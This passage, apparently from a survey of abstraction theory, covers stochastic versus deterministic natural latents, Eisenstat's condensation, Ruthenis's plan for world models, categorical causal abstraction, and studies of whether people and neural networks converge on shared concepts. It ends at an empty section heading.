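The bias of a coin or die poses a problem for the strict definition of redundancy. The exact bias has infinitely many digits, and no batch of flips or rolls determines them all, so it is not even approximately redundant. One could round it, but coarse rounding makes it a worse mediator, while fine rounding makes it more likely that the two batches give different rounded values.

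A looser definition avoids this problem. A *stochastic* natural latent satisfies mediation and a weaker form of redundancy, in which, given either part, the other adds almost no information about the latent. The latent may contain randomness that neither part reveals. "Working day, plus an unrelated coin toss" meets this definition exactly. A *deterministic* natural latent meets the strict definition, under which each part alone almost determines the latent.

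The bias of a coin meets the looser standard fairly well. A batch of 1,000 flips supplies about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and a second batch adds about half a bit. Doubling the number of flips always adds about half a bit, so longer batches don't remove this error, but they make it a smaller share of the total.

In a March 2025 draft, Wentworth and Lorell stated their guarantee in terms of stochastic latents. They preferred deterministic latents, for which translation is a function from one latent to the other. But stochastic latents are easier to find in data, by looking for three variables where conditioning on any one makes the other two independent. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to prove that whenever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a nearly as good deterministic one does too. This is easy in the exact case, because one can drop the coin toss and keep the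 block's label. The approximate case turned out to be very hard, and they offered a bounty for a proof.

In the example of the two friends, suppose a random label matches their answer with probability 0.96 when they agree, and a coin toss decides it when they disagree. This label has a mediation error of 0.059 bits and two redundancy errors of 0.105 bits each, for a total of 0.269 bits. The best deterministic latent is one friend's answer, with a total of 0.469 bits. Randomness reduces the total error by a factor of about 1.7. The conjecture was that this factor never exceeds one fixed number, whatever the example.

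In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published what they believed was a proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. It relied on a result from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which they had posted a day earlier. To resample a latent, one discards its value and draws a new one using only what X₂ implies about it. By construction, X₁ then adds no information about the new latent once one knows X₂. They claimed that the error in the other direction was also small, at most nine times the original errors.

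Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a counterexample to this limit, and later counterexamples showed that the ratio could be arbitrarily large. The proof had replaced the KL divergence with a simpler formula that is accurate only when the two distributions give nearly equal probabilities to every outcome. It shrank the errors to make the formula apply, but this left the ratios between very small probabilities unchanged, so the formula could still be badly wrong. Wentworth and Lorell checked the counterexample and accepted it. At that point they thought there was a more than 80 percent chance that it was a fatal flaw in a large part of their theory.

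Lorell recovered part of the result in October 2025, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average and is at most 1 bit, whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit. Under this measure, each error of a resampled latent is at most five times the sum of the original errors. This didn't settle the conjecture, because the resampled latent is still random. Lorell was also unsure whether the whole theory should switch to the new measure.

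Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, looked for cases where random latents have the greatest advantage. For two yes-or-no variables, the largest factor they found was about 1.82, when the variables agree about 89 percent of the time. They found no larger factor when they searched over variables with three values. They also noted that a constant, a copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂ are always available as simple latents. One of these always has an error no larger than the smallest of I(X₁; X₂), H(X₁ | X₂) and H(X₂ | X₁).

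This limit can be far from the best possible. A reader gave the example of two strings of random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are unrelated. If each half has 100 bits, each of the three simple latents has an error of 100 bits, but the shared half is an exact natural latent, with no error. A proof therefore couldn't rely on the simple latents alone.

A notice on the original August 2025 post now directs readers to a new proof, published a year later. Lorell produced it with the help of language models, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, verified it. The proof shows that for any two variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. Others have since reduced this factor to 96. The smallest factor that always works is probably close to 2. A later example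 shows that it is at least 1.948, slightly higher than Harwood and Gillen's search suggested.

The conjecture is therefore true, but so far the guarantee is of little practical use. With a factor of 96, it ensures a deterministic latent with an error below 1 bit only if the stochastic latent's total error is at most about 0.01 bits. For the two friends' random label, it ensures only a deterministic latent with an error below 26 bits, even though each friend's answer contains just one bit.

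The mistake concerned how to find latents that satisfy the strict form of redundancy. It doesn't affect the translation theorem in *Natural Latents*, which assumes that form.

### What the guarantee depends on

Alice and Bob must first agree on how to divide the world into parts. They need to agree on only one division and can disagree about everything else. Regrouping a system's variables can change which information is redundant, just as redefining them did in the earlier example of two particles. Suppose a room has four lamps. Lamps 1 and 3 are always in the same state, as are lamps 2 and 4, and the two pairs are independent. If one part is lamps 1 and 2 and the other is lamps 3 and 4, the natural latent is the state of both pairs, which is 2 bits when each lamp is on half of the time. If one part is lamps 1 and 3 and the other is lamps 2 and 4, the parts are independent and the natural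 latent is a constant.

Alice and Bob must also make identical predictions about those parts, because even a tiny disagreement can matter. Wentworth had raised this problem earlier, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Suppose two computer files each contain 10,000 random bits. Alice is sure that the files are unrelated, so her natural latent is a constant. Bob agrees, except that he allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that one file is a copy of the other. No event differs in probability by more than 0.001 between their models. Bob's natural latent is "the shared contents, if the files are copies", which has very small errors. It contains about 10 bits of information on average, none of which Bob can get from Alice's constant.

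This failure is less serious than it looks, because on 999 occasions out of 1,000 Bob's latent has the value "not copies" and he behaves just like Alice. The 10 bits come from a rare case that involves a great deal of information. The failure still weakens the suggestion that scientists could ensure their concepts carry over to future theories, because a new theory is usually interesting for making at least slightly different predictions. General relativity, one of the paper's own examples, agrees only approximately with Newton's theory of gravity, even where Newton's theory works well.

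The errors must also be small compared with the information the concept carries. Half a bit of uncertainty hardly matters if the concept carries 20 bits, but it can ruin a yes-or-no distinction. If Bob's model leaves 0.3 bits of the relationship between the parts unexplained, this mediation error weakens Alice's guarantee by the full 0.3 bits, however good her own latent is.

A different kind of objection is that the definition lumps together things that people normally keep apart. The position of a chair is roughly a natural latent over the chair's parts, because one can work it out from any leg and the small vibrations of the parts are otherwise nearly independent. The typical features of chairs are also roughly a natural latent, but over large samples of chairs. The first latent describes an object and can be changed by pushing the chair, while the second describes a category and could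 be changed only by building a great many unusual chairs. The definition does not distinguish these latents from each other or from the design shared by two copies of a poster.

This is an advantage for translation, since the proof works for any kind of concept, but it is incomplete as an account of what concepts are. The category example is also circular, because one has to know which things are chairs before collecting samples of them. Statistical clustering methods deal with a similar problem by starting from a guess, then alternately assigning items to groups and recalculating what each group has in common until neither changes. They often settle on one of a few stable answers. The definition of a natural latent only tests a proposed latent over parts that somebody has already chosen, and doesn't supply such a procedure.

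## How can many concepts and their relations be held in one model?

A natural latent, as Wentworth and Lorell define it, is a single concept over one choice of parts. A model of a town needs many concepts. The weather affects everyone, a busy period at the factory affects mainly its workers, and a headache affects one person. The model must record which parts of the town each concept applies to. It also needs the laws that relate the concepts, and the links between levels, such as how the state of the factory limits what each worker can do that day.

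### Condensation

*Condensation*, a theory Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, addresses how to organize many concepts together. It starts from a set of *given variables*, the things someone may need to know, and spreads the information in them over several latent variables. Each latent variable is labeled with the given variables it contributes to.

Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains the idea using the example of an information desk. The desk keeps notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. Each visitor asks all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to keep the pile small. A notebook on differential equations should be tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. If each subject's notebook had its own copy of that material, a clerk answering questions about both would carry it twice.

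In the mathematical version, the latents that contribute to a given variable must together determine it. Let Y_A be the latent with label A. The *conditioned score* of a set S of given variables is

score(S) = Σ H(Y_A | every Y_B whose label B contains all of A and more),

where the sum covers every label A that includes at least one member of S. The entropies are conditional because whoever fetches a latent also fetches all those with larger labels, so it need not repeat what they contain. For example, suppose a latent with a large label is a fair coin toss, and one with a smaller label inside it agrees with the toss 90 percent of the time. The second latent adds 0.469 bits to the score, not a full bit.

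The score is never lower than H(S), the entropy of the set. The latents in the sum determine everything in S, so their joint entropy is at least H(S). The sum is at least as large as that joint entropy, because it subtracts the overlap between latents only when one label contains the other. If the score equals H(S) for every set S, the latents form a *perfect condensation*.

### A town with three people

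Let a, b, n₁, n₂ and n₃ be independent fair bits. Bit a is whether it is raining, b is whether the factory is busy, and the other three are private facts about three people. Two of the people work at the factory and the third is retired, so the given variables are

X₁ = (a, b, n₁), X₂ = (a, b, n₂), X₃ = (a, n₃).

The natural arrangement makes each bit a separate latent. Bit a has all three people as its label, b has the two workers, and each private bit has one person. Answering a question about both workers then requires a, b, n₁ and n₂, which is 4 bits. The table compares this arrangement with others.

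| Arrangement | X₁ | X₃ | X₁ and X₂ | X₁ and X₃ | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible score (the entropy) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Each bit is a separate latent | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Each person's information is one latent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| All five bits are one latent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Separate latents, but b's label is all three people | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The second and fourth rows both store the data in 5 bits, so ordinary compression can't distinguish them. Condensation can, because with the single latent, someone has to read 5 bits to learn the 2 bits about the retired person. The last row contains the right concepts, but one has the wrong label, which shows up in the score for X₃.

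A perfect condensation has the lowest possible score for every set, so it doesn't matter which questions people ask most often. This removes part of the problem of choosing queries, though somebody still has to choose the given variables. Demski prefers to think of these variables as questions of interest, and they need not be directly observable.

The theory depends on people asking several questions at once. If visitors asked about only one person at a time, storing each person's information as one latent would score as well as the natural arrangement. Demski finds this assumption hard to justify except by the results it produces, since a question about two people can also be treated as a single, more complicated question. He suggests balancing retrieval requirements against storage requirements instead. In the example, the storage requirement would favour the natural arrangement, which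 takes 5 bits rather than 8.

### When a perfect condensation exists

A perfect condensation has to meet two conditions besides the rule that the latents determine the given variables:

- One can work out each latent from any single given variable in its label.
- The latents form a Bayes net in which arrows run from larger labels to the smaller labels they contain.

The first condition applies the redundancy condition for natural latents to each label separately. In the town, either worker's information reveals whether the factory is busy, and any one of the three people's information reveals whether it is raining.

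Some data have no perfect condensation. One example is two fair coins and a record of whether they match. Any two of these three variables are independent, so a latent that can be computed from either of two variables alone must be constant. That leaves only the three private latents, which the second condition requires to be independent, but the record depends on the coins. Storing all three variables separately takes 3 bits, while their joint entropy is 2 bits. If each coin instead has a latent whose label also includes the record, the whole set takes 2 bits, but the record alone also takes 2 bits, while its entropy is 1 bit. Demski adds that for some data even an approximately perfect condensation is impossible.

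### When two condensations agree

Suppose Alice uses the natural arrangement for the town. Bob uses the same one, except that he replaces b with a bit c that is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. His scores are also perfect, because anyone who fetches c also has a and can work out b. But c by itself gives no information about b, so Bob's latent doesn't match Alice's. The pair (a, b) still contains the same information as the pair (a, c), because each pair determines the other.

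The exact agreement theorem is about such collections. Take two perfect condensations of the same given variables, and any label A. In each, collect the latent with that label and all the latents with larger labels that contain A. Each collection determines the other. The proof extends the argument that a mediator determines everything redundant:

1. Let R be Alice's collection. One can work out R from any single given variable in A, and therefore from Bob's latents that contribute to that variable.
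2. Take two variables in A. The latents Bob needs for the first are independent of those he needs for the second, once one knows the latents that contribute to both. Since R is a function of either group, these shared latents must determine it.
3. Compare this shared collection with the latents for a third variable in A, and continue. Each comparison removes the latents that don't contribute to the new variable. In the end, only those whose labels contain all of A are left, and they determine R.

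When condensations are imperfect, each comparison adds some error, and information can end up in a latent with a slightly different label. The approximate theorem therefore compares Alice's latent with a somewhat larger collection of Bob's. It bounds the remaining uncertainty by how much the latents violate the independence that the Bayes net requires. In *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat (2026) calls this an approximate uniqueness theorem and hopes it will help explain why people can learn language from each other and why different neural networks learn partly similar representations.

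The perfect case is too strict for most data, because a single observation rarely reveals a latent completely. Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) therefore defines an *almost perfect condensation*. The number of latents must be limited, and a large enough group of the given variables in a latent's label must almost determine that latent. The independence that the Bayes net requires must also nearly hold.

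His example uses dice with unknown biases. Each observation is the sum from rolling two of the dice, and each die appears in many observations. A single sum gives very little information about either die, but the biases can be estimated quite precisely from many sums. With suitable numbers of dice and observations, the biases and the leftover noise form an almost perfect condensation.

How closely two such condensations match depends on their labels. If the labels within each condensation differ by enough given variables, Eisenstat expects a one-to-one match between the latents. If this is true of only one condensation, its individual latents match groups of latents in the other. If it is true of neither, any latent in one can be determined from a small number of latents in the other. He says theorems like these can be proved, but he describes them only informally and wants less artificial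 examples.

Two summaries of the same system may not match one to one, as a random walk shows. Suppose a walker moves one step left or right at random 1,000 times. Alice summarises the path by noting the position at step 500, then at a step in the middle of each half, and so on. Bob does the same but starts at step 480. Bob's first note predicts Alice's first note with a typical error of about 4.5 steps. If one of his finer notes gives the position at step 505, using both notes reduces the typical error to about 2. Neither set of notes is the correct one, but we can work out most of what is in any one of Alice's notes from a few of Bob's. Eisenstat asks whether this kind of match is the best one can expect for a random walk.

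### Condensation and natural latents

A natural latent always gives a simple condensation, in which the latent is labelled with the set of all parts and each part also has a private latent containing its own value. For any set of parts, the score exceeds the entropy by the set's mediation error plus the uncertainty about the natural latent that remains after observing the set. Both terms are zero for an exact natural latent, so it gives a perfect condensation.

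In the other direction, a condensation provides a latent for any group of given variables. This latent is the collection of all the condensation's latents that contribute to more than one member of the group. If the condensation is perfect, the members are independent given the collection, and any one member can be left out and the rest still determine the collection. For the three people in the town, the collection is a and b. Any two people reveal both bits, but the retired person alone doesn't reveal b, so the collection is only a weak form of natural latent.

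No exact natural latent exists over all three people, because the weather is the only information that all of them reveal, and the two workers still have something in common once the weather is known. The collection becomes a natural latent in the usual sense when no smaller group has information of its own. Rain alone is a natural latent for one worker and the retired person, while a and b together are a natural latent for the two workers. One condensation holds several natural latents and shows how they fit together, which no single natural latent could do.

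### Clusters within clusters

Condensation also gives sensible latents for data that fall into clusters. Suppose 36 points on a plane belong to four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. Clusters in the same group have centres near each other, and all four clusters have the same shape, which can be round or stretched along one of two diagonals. There are several ways to model these points:

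- One can generate the points in order, with each depending on all the earlier ones. The score is perfect for the first point and for the whole set, but reading the last point requires everything.
- One can generate all the points from a single list of random numbers, as some neural networks do. This also works well for the whole set and badly for small ones.
- One can use a latent for each cluster's centre, one for each group's centre, one for the shape, and a private latent for each point. This has a much better score for most sets.

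The third model is still imperfect because one point gives only a rough idea of its cluster's centre. But the score favours the model most people would call the right one, even though it doesn't directly reward models for being easy to understand.

### What the score leaves out

Condensation gives a score for an arrangement but no general method for finding a good one. It also doesn't account for the computation needed to get an answer from the latents, which Demski considers a serious limitation for a model of thought.

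Replacing entropies with the actual lengths of notes creates another problem. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and each flip is a given variable. The bias is a useful latent because it reduces the entropy of every flip. But written notes need at least one symbol per flip, even if the coin lands heads 99.999 percent of the time and a flip carries only 0.00018 bits, so knowing the bias doesn't shorten them. One could group several flips into each given variable, but Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, prefers to give symbols different lengths, so that a common result can take up much less than one bit. He has not fully worked out this version.

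The clustering example assumes that each point always belongs to the same cluster. A latent's label is a fixed list of given variables, which is a problem when the thing the latent describes moves.

### Objects that move

Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. Five live cells can form a pattern called a *glider*, which returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. A glider fits in a three-by-three square, so after 12 steps, when it has moved three cells diagonally, it is entirely outside the square where it started.

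The glider is a good candidate for a high-level object. On a 100 by 100 grid with opposite edges joined, a single glider has 10,000 possible positions and 16 combinations of direction and stage of the cycle, so specifying it takes about 17.3 bits, compared with 10,000 bits for an arbitrary grid. The glider's position, direction and stage also follow a simple law that depends only on those quantities, so they form a closed summary.

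However, a glider moves, so no fixed list of cells identifies it. A label listing its present cells soon becomes wrong, and listing every cell doesn't locate it. Constructive abstraction has the same difficulty because it requires each high-level variable to summarise its own group of low-level variables. Two gliders can pass through the same cells at different times, so the grid can't be divided into a separate group of cells for each glider.

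Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, makes this problem part of a plan to produce a complete, human-readable model of the world. For the sake of AI safety, he wants the knowledge such a model would contain without building an AI system that acts on its own. The plan has three parts: learning abstractions over known variables, recognising them when they move to other variables, and sorting raw data so that the first part can work at all.

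### Building a hierarchy

For known variables, Ruthenis's *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* proposes the following procedure:

1. For every set of variables, find all the information that each member of the set contains.
2. Remove from each set's information whatever a larger set containing it also shares.
3. Delete the sets that have nothing left.
4. Draw an arrow from each remaining set to the smaller ones it contains.

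Applied to the town, this produces the same latents as the natural arrangement:

| Set | Shared information | What remains after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂ and X₃ | a | a |
| X₁ and X₂ | a, b | b |
| X₁ and X₃ | a | Nothing |
| X₂ and X₃ | a | Nothing |
| X₁ | a, b, n₁ | n₁ |
| X₂ | a, b, n₂ | n₂ |
| X₃ | a, n₃ | n₃ |

Ruthenis calls the items in the last column factors, and warns that a factor may have no clear meaning alone. In a toy shop's catalogue, one factor might be whatever distinguishes toys from other products. To get the concept of a toy, one has to add back the factors above it, just as Bob's c only makes sense together with a.

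The groups can overlap. In one of his examples, a company and a political movement are each high-level systems made up of three people, and one person belongs to both. Some parts of the world can also have more levels than others, so removing the same amount of detail everywhere can't produce every concept.

The procedure assumes that one can separate the shared information cleanly. The number of possible sets also grows very quickly. The 36 points in the clustering example have about 69 billion.

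It also leaves out *synergistic information*, which a whole group of variables contains but no smaller part of the group does. The simplest case is whether two coins match. Ruthenis describes a picture in which eight neighbouring cells are live and all the others are dead. We learn something about the whole picture from the shape those cells make, but almost nothing about any particular cell.

Ruthenis proposes adding a new variable for each group's synergistic information and then running the procedure as before. This counts some information twice. Two coins have an entropy of 2 bits, but adding a variable for whether they match makes the description 3 bits long. He calls this a major inconvenience and offers a tentative solution, which he says may be confused.

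The field of *partial information decomposition* similarly divides information into unique, redundant and synergistic amounts. Its totals add up correctly because it calculates these amounts without defining a variable for each one. But its researchers have not agreed on how to measure redundant information among many variables, so it doesn't yet supply the missing method. Matching coins also prevent a perfect condensation, so both theories have trouble with the same kind of information.

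### Recognising the same thing elsewhere

Ruthenis calls the ability to recognise a known structure in new variables "truesight". The idea is to try different transformations of the data until a structure appears that is easy to describe with the concepts one already has. For the glider, a suitable transformation is a four-by-four window that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Inside the window, the same four patterns repeat forever, and the ordinary methods for fixed variables apply again.

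Someone who knows the 16 forms of a glider can find one on the 100 by 100 grid with at most 160,000 comparisons. Someone who has never seen a glider doesn't know which window to follow. They need many examples lined up in the same way to learn the pattern, but they can't line them up without already knowing it. The third part of Ruthenis's plan is to solve this problem by sorting raw data into suitable sets of examples.

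In September 2025, he considered the theory of the first part well developed, but he had an informal understanding of the second and only preliminary ideas about the third. He thought the whole plan might take three to five years. Even his assessment of the first part seems generous, because it still has the problem of double counting.

Ruthenis also argues that good compression should find the hierarchy automatically, because storing shared information once is the shortest way to describe the world. The town is a counterexample to this general claim, since its separate latents take 5 bits in total and a single undivided latent also takes 5. Demski similarly points out that the shortest computer program that produces a set of data can be an incomprehensible mess. Ruthenis would measure length in a language that people can read, such as Python, so that the definition of an opaque encoding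 would count toward its length. This might exclude a large neural network, but it doesn't guarantee that a short program will have well-organised parts.

Another reader objected that a good world model needs something like wants, because there are endless facts to learn about wrinkled shirts and no other way to decide which are worth learning. Ruthenis replied that one could choose the training data to suit the subject. He added that people store concepts in pieces and combine them only when needed, for example to imagine a triangular light bulb. Combining concepts only when needed helps with storage, but the choice of training data still depends on someone's purpose.

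A reader who works on *program induction*, the automatic writing of programs that explain data, said the plan would require a revolution in that field. Researchers there have suggested hierarchical representations for decades and already use neural networks to search for programs. The reader asked whether work on natural abstractions had produced any practical algorithms. Ruthenis said new tools can make an old problem much easier, but he chose to explain his reasons for optimism privately. His public posts clearly describe the problem of moving structures but don't contain a tested method for solving it.

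### Diagrams as a language for relations

A modeler who has the right concepts still needs a way to write down how they relate and to check that the relations are consistent. Category theory, a branch of mathematics, provides two kinds of diagram for this. A *category* consists of objects and arrows between them, and any arrow from A to B combines with any arrow from B to C to make an arrow from A to C.

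A *string diagram* has a wire for each variable and a box for each process that turns some variables into others. In the barometer's diagram, the wire for air pressure splits in two. One branch enters a box that produces the needle's position, and the other enters a box that produces rain. To represent pushing the needle to "low", we replace the needle's box with a fixed value and leave the rest of the diagram unchanged. No wire leads from the needle to rain, so pushing the needle has no effect on rain.

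In a *commutative diagram*, all routes between the same two points give the same result. The squares for closure and causal abstraction in earlier sections are examples. Drawing them this way is useful because squares can be joined together.

In the earlier example of two farms and two mills, each farm delivers 90 percent of its wheat in total. We now also assume that each mill turns 80 percent of the wheat it receives into flour. The bottom row of the diagram goes from the two harvests to the two deliveries to the two amounts of flour. The top row goes from total grown to total delivered to total flour. The upward arrows add each pair of numbers. With harvests of 80 and 20 tonnes, the mills receive 52 and 38 tonnes and produce 41.6 and 30.4 tonnes of flour, which add up to 72. Along the top row, 100 tonnes grown becomes 90 delivered and then 72 of flour, the same total.

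If the left and right squares each commute, the outer rectangle does too, and we don't have to check the route from harvests to flour separately. If the second mill produced only 70 percent, only the right square would fail to commute, so we would know which part of the summary to repair. Squares also join vertically, so a summary of a summary is valid if each step is valid.

In *On the Equivalence of Causal Models* (2022), Jun Otsuka and Hayato Saigo treat a causal model as a string diagram in which every wire has a set of possible values and every box has a table of probabilities. One model is an abstraction of another if there is a map for each wire such that running any process in the detailed model and then mapping its outputs gives the same result as mapping its inputs and then running the corresponding process in the abstract model. They prove that calculations about interventions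 then translate consistently between the models.

In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Eigil Rischel and Sebastian Weichwald (2021) study approximate summaries. They require that if one simplifies a model twice, the total error is at most the sum of the errors of the two steps. KL divergence does not have this property. Suppose three models give an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01. The KL divergence of the second from the first is 0.21 bits, and that of the third from the second is 0.86 bits, but that of the third from the first is 2.33 bits, more than twice the sum. Rischel and Weichwald therefore use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence that Lorell used for natural latents, and prove that their measure of error meets the requirement.

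These results let a modeler build a large model from parts and check each part separately. They don't determine which parts to use, and they allow the uninformative summary that merges every state into one.

### The missing theory of high-level laws

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents identify which variables matter but give little information about the laws that connect them. Suppose that in each of two buildings, the lamps are always either all on or all off. In one building they never change, and in the other they all switch every minute. At any moment, the natural latent over the lamps in either building is whether they are on. One can find the law by watching how this variable changes, but that is a separate task.

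A model also needs a more compact form of the gas law than a table. If volume, temperature and amount of gas can each take 100 values, a table of pressures has a million entries, but one short equation can replace it. Natural latents give no reason to expect such an equation, or a general way to find it.

Condensation doesn't fill this gap, because a law often relates variables that have little information in common. For example, suppose a fixed amount of gas has a volume of 1 or 2 litres and a temperature of 300 or 600 kelvin, with all four combinations equally likely. The pressure is proportional to temperature divided by volume, so it has three possible values and an entropy of 1.5 bits. For any two of the three variables, only a constant can be computed from each one alone, so no perfect condensation exists. If the latents for volume and temperature both also list pressure in their labels,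 every set of variables has the lowest possible score except pressure alone, which scores 2 bits.

This arrangement records that pressure depends on volume and temperature, but not how. The exact relationship is in the function that calculates pressure from the latents, and the score doesn't count that function's length. Demski points out that anything that never varies is background knowledge in the probabilistic version, so it doesn't need a latent. His notebook version is more promising here because the notebook with every tag can contain instructions for using the others, and the length of those instructions counts.

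Like natural latents, condensation does not determine the format of a concept. Alice's b and Bob's c fit into equally good condensations, so the score does not favor either, even if one is much easier to use.

Wentworth also wants a way to generate realistic low-level detail from a summary. This can be done for a gas by drawing molecular velocities from the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, but knowing a tree's height and species is not enough to place its leaves realistically. A perfect condensation would make this possible in principle, because one could choose values for the latents with the largest labels first and work down the Bayes net. In the town, that means choosing the weather, then whether the factory is busy, and then each person's private facts. For a real tree, one would first have to find the latents and their probabilities, and condensation has no general method for finding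 them.

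## Do different observers in fact arrive at the same summaries?

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives conditions under which one observer's concepts determine another's, but it does not show that real observers meet them. Testing that requires comparing actual observers, such as people from different cultures or neural networks trained in different ways. Philosophers had already disagreed about what the result would be.

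### What philosophers expect

In *On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World* (1975), W. V. O. Quine begins with a trivial case of different descriptions that fit the same evidence. Suppose someone swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook. In the new version, electrons are made of molecules, which seems to contradict the original, yet both versions predict the same observations. Quine counts them as one theory in different words, because swapping the words back turns one into the other.

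Quine believed that some rival theories fit every possible observation equally well and can't be reconciled by reinterpreting their words. He had no convincing example. The best-known candidate is a pair of theories, one describing an infinite universe and the other a finite one in which everything shrinks as it moves away from the centre, but reinterpreting words such as "length" reconciles them. If Quine is right, accurate prediction alone doesn't force observers to agree, so any agreement needs a further explanation.

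Daniel Dennett expected more agreement. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argues that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full listing, even if nobody has found that description. One of his examples is a picture of black bars with varying amounts of noise. If the picture has 900 dots, a full listing takes 900 bits. When noise has flipped 1 percent of the dots, listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits, plus a few to describe the bars. With 10 percent noise, the exceptions take about 422 bits, and with 25 percent they take about 730. At 50 percent, the noise has erased the bars, so describing the picture this way saves nothing.

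Dennett also imagines two observers who see different patterns in the same noisy data. One might use a simple pattern and accept many errors, while the other uses a complicated pattern with fewer errors. Both could make money by betting on their predictions, and Dennett sees no further fact about which pattern is real. His view therefore implies that observers will agree where one pattern saves far more than any other, and may differ where several save about the same.

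Pluralists believe that the same things can be sorted correctly in many ways, and that people choose among these according to their interests. John Dupré, who defends this view in *The Disorder of Things* (1993), points out that botanists placed onions and garlic in the lily family, a grouping of little use to a cook or a florist. The choice of description also depends on scale. Ray optics treats light as travelling in lines, and it predicts infinite brightness along the curve that sunlight forms at the bottom of a cup. Wave optics removes the infinity, but Robert Batterman argues in *The Devil in the Details* (2002) that we still need the rays to explain the pattern of light there. Pluralists expect observers to agree when they have similar interests and work at the same scale.

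The natural abstraction hypothesis is compatible with much of what pluralists believe about scale, since Wentworth allows different summaries to be natural for different regions. Wentworth and the pluralists disagree mainly about the role of observers' interests. Wentworth expects minds with very different goals to choose from roughly the same set of summaries.

### What people have in common

Experiments support Wentworth's point that children need only a few examples to learn a word. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum taught new words to adults and preschool children using one or three pictures. After seeing three Dalmatians called "feps", both groups mostly applied the word only to Dalmatians. After seeing only one, they were more willing to apply it to other dogs.

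Suppose a learner sees three Dalmatians, each called a "fep", and one dog in 20 is a Dalmatian. If "fep" meant "dog", three dogs picked at random would all be Dalmatians only once in 8,000 times. The three examples therefore favour "Dalmatian" over "dog" by a factor of 8,000, while a single example would favour it by a factor of only 20. But this calculation requires a short list of candidate meanings, such as "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal", because otherwise the learner would also have to consider arbitrary ones such as "Dalmatian or teapot".

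Language can affect how people group things. In *A Cross-Linguistic Study of Early Word Meaning*, Mutsumi Imai and Dedre Gentner (1997) taught new nouns to American and Japanese children. When the noun named a complicated object, such as a lemon squeezer, both groups applied it to things with the same shape. For a simple lump of material, the Americans still preferred shape, but the Japanese children had no clear preference. For a substance such as sand, the Japanese children preferred the same material, and the Americans had no clear preference. English grammar separates objects from substances more than Japanese does, and this difference seems to have affected the children's choices mainly when the item was ambiguous.

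Colour words show a similar mixture of agreement and variation. In the World Color Survey, speakers of 110 unwritten languages named 330 colour samples. Paul Kay and Terry Regier (2003), in *Resolving the Question of Color Naming Universals*, calculated the centre of each word's range and measured how closely the centres matched across languages. They matched more closely than in any of 1,000 artificial data sets made by shifting each language's colours by a random amount. The boundaries between words still vary. Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has a boundary between two colour words within what English speakers call green, and none between green and blue.

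Efficiency allows even more variety in kinship terms. *Kinship Categories Across Languages Reflect General Communicative Principles* (Charles Kemp and Terry Regier, 2012) examines the terms for relatives in 487 languages. The systems varied widely, but most came close to the best possible balance between being simple and distinguishing relatives precisely. Like Dennett's two observers, speakers of these languages summarize the same relationships in different ways that work about equally well.

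People agree more about living things. The biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished 137 bird species in a part of New Guinea and found that local people had names for 136. But people's interests can change how they sort the same organisms. In *Categorization and Reasoning Among Tree Experts* (1997), Douglas Medin and colleagues asked taxonomists, landscapers and park maintenance workers to sort 48 kinds of tree. The landscapers sorted mainly by use, such as putting good street trees together. But when they judged which trees would share a biological property, they relied more on botanical kinship than on their own groups. The same person can therefore use one summary for a particular purpose and another for general prediction, which supports part of Dupré's view and part of Wentworth's.

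None of these studies can separate the influence of the world from that of the human mind. Colour words, for example, might cluster because human eyes have three types of colour receptor. Neural networks should make a better test, because researchers can change both their architecture and their training data.

### Comparing neural networks

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called the input's *representation*. Lists from two networks may have different lengths, so one can't compare them number by number, but one can compare which inputs each network treats as similar. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained with different goals and on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

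Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They then compared networks trained only on images with networks trained only on text, using 1,024 pictures and their captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that the image network represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with the text network, then counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models agreed more with the image networks, but the best score was 0.16, or 1.6 matches out of ten on average. Chance would give about 0.1 matches. They left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise, or mostly disagreement.

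"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks have a better chance of finding the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. The paper also proves that certain learners would learn the same measure of similarity in an idealised world where every type of data records every event without losing information. Real data do lose information. For example, a caption can't fully convey a solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph a belief in free speech. However, the text and image networks' representations were more similar when the captions were longer.

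*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as "already overwhelming", but adds that there is no consensus about what the networks are converging to. Other work from the same year makes "overwhelming" hard to defend without specifying the kind of similarity.

### Does the agreement survive statistical controls?

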